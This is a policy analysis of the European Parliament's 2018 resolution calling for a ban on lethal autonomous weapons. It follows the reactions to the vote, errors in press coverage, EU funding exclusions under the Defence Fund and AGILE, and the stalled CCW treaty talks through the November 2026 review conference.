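The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told EU governments to heed the resolution and start negotiating a ban treaty without delay. It presented the vote as part of a growing movement and quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who on 25 September called weapons that select and attack targets on their own "morally repugnant". There was some evidence of this growth in April, when Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the governments calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26, according to Kayser and Beck.

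In PAX's *European parliament for killer robot ban*, Kayser said the resolution would "add to the momentum toward the next step" and that most European countries saw the need for concrete measures. The second claim is plausible if a political declaration counts as a concrete measure, but most of those countries did not want the measure Parliament had asked for.

The Future of Life Institute hoped that statements like Parliament's could help sway the countries still resisting a ban. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped write the open letters that Parliament cited, was pleased that politicians were listening to scientists. "We cannot let a few nations hold the world hostage," he told Conn. But the four countries that Conn named as the strongest opponents were all outside the EU, so their governments had little reason to care what its Parliament thought. The resolution was more likely to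 influence EU governments such as Germany's, whose voters also elect members of the European Parliament. Even a united EU would still have had to persuade the United States and Russia, or negotiate without them.

Christof Heyns was the most cautious. His 2013 report to the UN had called for a moratorium on developing the weapons, partly because no one could rely on them to judge whether harm to civilians was proportionate. By 2018 he wanted a complete ban. He was glad that his research had an effect, but said in the University of Pretoria's *European Parliament resolution to ban killer robots cites UP Law research* (2018) that there was "a long way to go", partly because of the security concerns of the most powerful countries. His caution fits the record of the August talks better than the more hopeful reactions do.

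Anna Fotyga, a Polish member of the Conservative group, raised the military objection during the debate. She said NATO representatives had told Parliament's defence subcommittee that no Western democracy had a fully autonomous lethal weapon. She argued that the threat came mainly from authoritarian governments, which were unlikely to obey a ban. If she was right, a treaty would mostly restrict countries that were already holding back. Supporters of a ban could reply that a treaty would at least make it harder for Western governments to change their minds.

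### Press reports

Some news reports made the vote sound more powerful than it was. The BBC's headline, *MEPs vote to ban 'killer robots' on battlefield*, suggests that members outlawed the weapons, though the article correctly says that they called for an international ban. The resolution was not binding, so it did not change which weapons were legal. Parliament's press office may have encouraged the mistake, since its release, which the New Zealand site Scoop reproduced, referred to "the resolution on banning autonomous weapon systems".

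Only Parliament had taken a stance, and the member states still had no common position on a ban, but Psaledakis began her Reuters report with "The European Union took a stance". The Japan Times (2018) ran a very similar report that named the European Parliament in its opening sentence. The Brussels Times' headline, *European Parliament speaks out against “killer robots”*, was more accurate than the BBC's. The technology site Verdict correctly reported that the text was non-binding, but it gave the number of votes against as 57 instead of 47.

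The November meeting in Geneva could at most decide to start negotiating a treaty. The BBC mistakenly described it as negotiations at which campaigners hoped for agreement on a ban, and Reuters also wrote of "international negotiations".

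## What became of the three demands

Eight years after the vote, some autonomous weapons are ineligible for EU defence funding, and the member states' joint position in Geneva is closer to Parliament's than it was in 2018. Negotiations on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons have still not begun.

### The common position

The Council can adopt a formal decision setting out the EU's position on a foreign policy question, and member states must then align their national policies with it. It does not appear to have adopted one on autonomous weapons, either before the November 2018 meeting or since. EU diplomats have instead continued to deliver joint statements at the UN. These express a common position, since all the governments have to accept the wording, but member states do not have the same duty to follow them.

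That position had changed by October 2025, when EU diplomats told a General Assembly committee that "context-appropriate human judgment and control must be retained" over these weapons. They also described a "two-tier approach" as a path towards "possible prohibition and regulation" (European Union, *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly 1st Committee*, 2025). Under this approach, states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the others. A munition that could not tell a soldier from a farmer would presumably fall in the first tier. One that attacks only military radars, within an area and time that an officer has chosen, might fall in the second.

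A month later, the European Union (2025) recalled its "support" for the two-tier approach in a paper submitted with Norway, Ukraine and six other countries to the yearly meeting of the CCW's parties. There was little chance to discuss the paper there. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegations skipped the general debate.

In 2018 France had opposed a treaty and the Netherlands had seen no need for new law. By 2022 both had joined Germany, Finland, Spain, Sweden and Norway in proposing a two-tier approach that included a ban on weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A Dutch ambassador later chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, and the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* called for "clear and technology-agnostic measures" where existing law does not suffice. Britain, another reluctant government,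 left the EU in 2020 and no longer has a say in EU statements.

Neither EU document from 2025 calls for a treaty. In the October statement, the EU welcomed work on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and governments could put both tiers into a non-binding political declaration. In both documents, the EU names the CCW as the relevant forum and expects it to produce "concrete results by the end of 2026", which was the EU's test for the review conference that November.

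The EU's wording also still reflects the old disagreement about definitions. Parliament defines lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons without meaningful human control, so nobody could "retain" such control over one. The governments evidently use the term for a wider class of weapons, some of which humans can control well enough. The wider definition makes it easier to regulate weapons that armies want to keep, but it also lets a government promise human control over autonomous weapons without promising to give any of them up.

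It is hard to show that the resolution caused any of these changes. Neither document mentions Parliament, and the governments had other reasons to change their positions, including years of talks in Geneva and pressure from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has called for binding rules since 2021. The resolution may have helped ministers who already wanted to take a stronger position.

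### Parliament's own line since 2018

Parliament repeated its call on 20 January 2021, in a resolution on the civil and military uses of artificial intelligence. Members again asked for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems, and insisted that a human exercising meaningful control must make the decision to select a target and use lethal force. The resolution also went beyond weapons to cover AI in areas such as health care and the courts.

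The majority was much smaller, at 364 to 274 with 52 abstentions. Because the text covered so many other subjects, the vote is poor evidence that members had become less supportive of the ban.

Parliament could adopt the resolution alone, but it had to agree laws with the member states' governments in the Council. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which the two passed jointly, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. In October 2026 Parliament adopted a defence funding law, also agreed with the governments, that describes autonomous weapons much more narrowly than its 2018 resolution did. The narrower wording therefore shows what Parliament was willing to accept, and not necessarily what it would have written alone.

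### EU money

Parliament had little success with its March 2018 position against funding autonomous weapons, but it did better with the much larger European Defence Fund. Its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 20 February 2019, five months after the resolution. Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* (2019) announced that the group had managed to exclude "killer robots" from the Fund. The exclusion became law in Regulation 2021/697, which set up the Fund.

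The resolution probably helped here, because the negotiators could point to the 566 votes it had recently won. However, in its release the Greens/EFA group credited its own negotiators and its earlier legislative work, and did not mention the resolution. The Greens lost on nearly everything else. By their account, the deal allowed spending on weapons of mass destruction, white phosphorus and depleted uranium ammunition, and did not let Parliament scrutinise how the Fund spent its money. Autonomous weapons may have been the easiest exclusion for governments to accept, since they said they had none.

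The latest test was AGILE, a programme that will pay small companies to develop new defence technology quickly during 2027. Parliament adopted it on 6 October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions. According to *Plenary round-up* (2026), a summary by Parliament's research service (EPRS), the programme will share €115 million among 20 to 30 projects. That is roughly €4 million to €6 million each.

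The Greens say that AGILE does not fund autonomous weapons. The compromise text attached to the Council of the EU's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026) supports their claim for only some of these weapons. It bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that carry out "strikes against humans" without the "possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the attack. The Fund's regulation uses the same wording. The numbering of the AGILE clause suggests that the negotiators added it to the Commission's proposal, which otherwise excluded only products that international law already prohibits.

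The first of the formula's three important limits is that it requires only the "possibility" of control. A company can apply for money if its weapon allows an operator to exercise control, even if armies later use it in a mode where nobody does. The People's Party's 2018 definition also depended on what a system enabled the operator to do.

The second limit is the restriction to "strikes against humans"; Parliament's definition had covered individual targets of any kind. The restriction is also unclear in practice, because the text does not specify whether an attack on a crewed tank is a strike against the people inside.

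The exclusion does not rule out money for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". Parliament had also exempted defensive weapons in 2018, but only those designed to stop fast-moving threats such as missiles. A gun that guards a base and fires at approaching soldiers would not have qualified for that exemption, but its maker could argue that it is a defensive countermeasure and therefore eligible for the money.

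The table shows how both texts apply to four weapons. The answers in the first two rows are based on the assumption that choosing the area and time of an attack is not enough to count as meaningful control.

| Weapon | Ban Parliament wanted in 2018 | AGILE funding |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts soldiers and has no radio link | Covered | Excluded |
| Munition that hunts uncrewed radars and has no radio link | Covered | Allowed |
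| Munition that selects a lorry and its driver while an operator can call off the attack | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Exempt | Allowed |

Enforcement may also be weak at first. The Commission can award a grant based on the applicant's own declaration that it is eligible. It must complete a final evaluation before it pays, and must end the agreement if the company turns out to be ineligible. But according to the preamble, the Commission should also ensure that checks on this exclusion neither burden applicants unduly nor delay the programme, and the names of the outside experts who help assess proposals will stay secret. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how strictly officials had interpreted "meaningful human control".

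AGILE also bars funding for anything that international law prohibits, and under its preamble, eligibility should follow developments in that law. A treaty in force for EU countries could therefore widen the funding ban without a new vote in Parliament, but AGILE ends in 2027 and a treaty by then is very unlikely.

### Did Europe lose its edge?

The People's Party had warned in 2018 that too many restrictions could make Europe lose its technological edge. AGILE lists "reinforcing the technological edge of Member States" among its aims, and the exclusion appears a few articles later. Its preamble stresses the military importance of cheap, unmanned autonomous systems in Ukraine. The EU's lawmakers evidently thought they could fund a great deal of military autonomy while refusing to fund the excluded kind.

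European governments have shown that they will drop a restriction if they think it puts them at too great a disadvantage. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2025 and 2026 for this reason. The exclusion of autonomous weapons remained in place despite this shift in attitudes, which suggests that governments do not expect it to weaken their armies much.

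The exclusion from EU funding covers little. A company can take EU money for a drone that navigates on its own, recognises a vehicle and proposes an attack, provided that an operator is able to decide whether to carry it out. Governments can also fund the excluded weapons with their own money. So the exclusion does not show that a broad ban would be harmless, and there is no public list of rejected projects from which to estimate any harm from even this narrow one. It does count against the claim that any restriction Europe accepts alone must hold it back.

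### The treaty

The parties to the CCW did not start negotiations at their November 2018 meeting, which Parliament had set as its deadline. They gave the Group of Governmental Experts another year of discussion and cut its meetings to seven days, three fewer than the group had recommended. The experts added an eleventh guiding principle in 2019. The parties did not ask them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" until 2023, and again did not decide whether it would be binding.

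Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support rose to 163 in October 2026, according to the same group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they do not oblige anyone to negotiate.

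The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair (United Nations, 2026). The ICRC had judged a draft of the report a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that the head of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had jointly argued that the November review conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules.

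The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Midway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and others opposed a specific mandate to negotiate one, according to a Swiss press summary reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It also tried to limit when the EU, which is not a party to the convention, could speak.

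*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the conference's last night. The newsletter openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The conference had started from a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

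The experts therefore have two more years to draft an instrument by consensus, and a later meeting will have to decide whether it is binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward". RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Genève* (2026), reporting with the news agency AFP, concluded that states had agreed on nothing beyond further talks. Moving from a list of elements to drafting an instrument is some progress. But Parliament had asked for negotiations on a ban to start, and the conference removed both the negotiations and the prohibitions from its text. The outcome is also hard to reconcile with the EU's demand for concrete results by the end of 2026.

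France and Germany now accept that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited, so the split among EU governments is less of an obstacle than it was in 2018. The vetoes in Geneva are a bigger obstacle than that split.

Governments have largely followed the order Mogherini wanted in 2018, discussing the substance first and the type of instrument later. This approach produced an agreed set of elements, but it did not win over the United States or Russia, and it gave both more opportunities to weaken the text. Her worry that a treaty would be empty without the main military powers is still partly justified.

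The delay also weakened Austria's argument that states should agree on rules before the weapons reached the battlefield. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, published before the conference, called autonomous weapons "already a reality". This does not strictly contradict the People's Party, which had meant machines that rewrite their own orders, because the ICRC counts any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention as autonomous. But because such weapons already exist, negotiators now have to restrict something that armies own and companies sell, which is usually harder than banning something nobody has yet.

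Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW. The General Assembly can open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Parliament's 2018 wording allowed for this. In its 2025 statements, the EU still treated the CCW as the relevant forum. If EU governments keep that position until the experts finish their work in 2028, Russia and the United States will keep their veto over the treaty that Parliament asked for.
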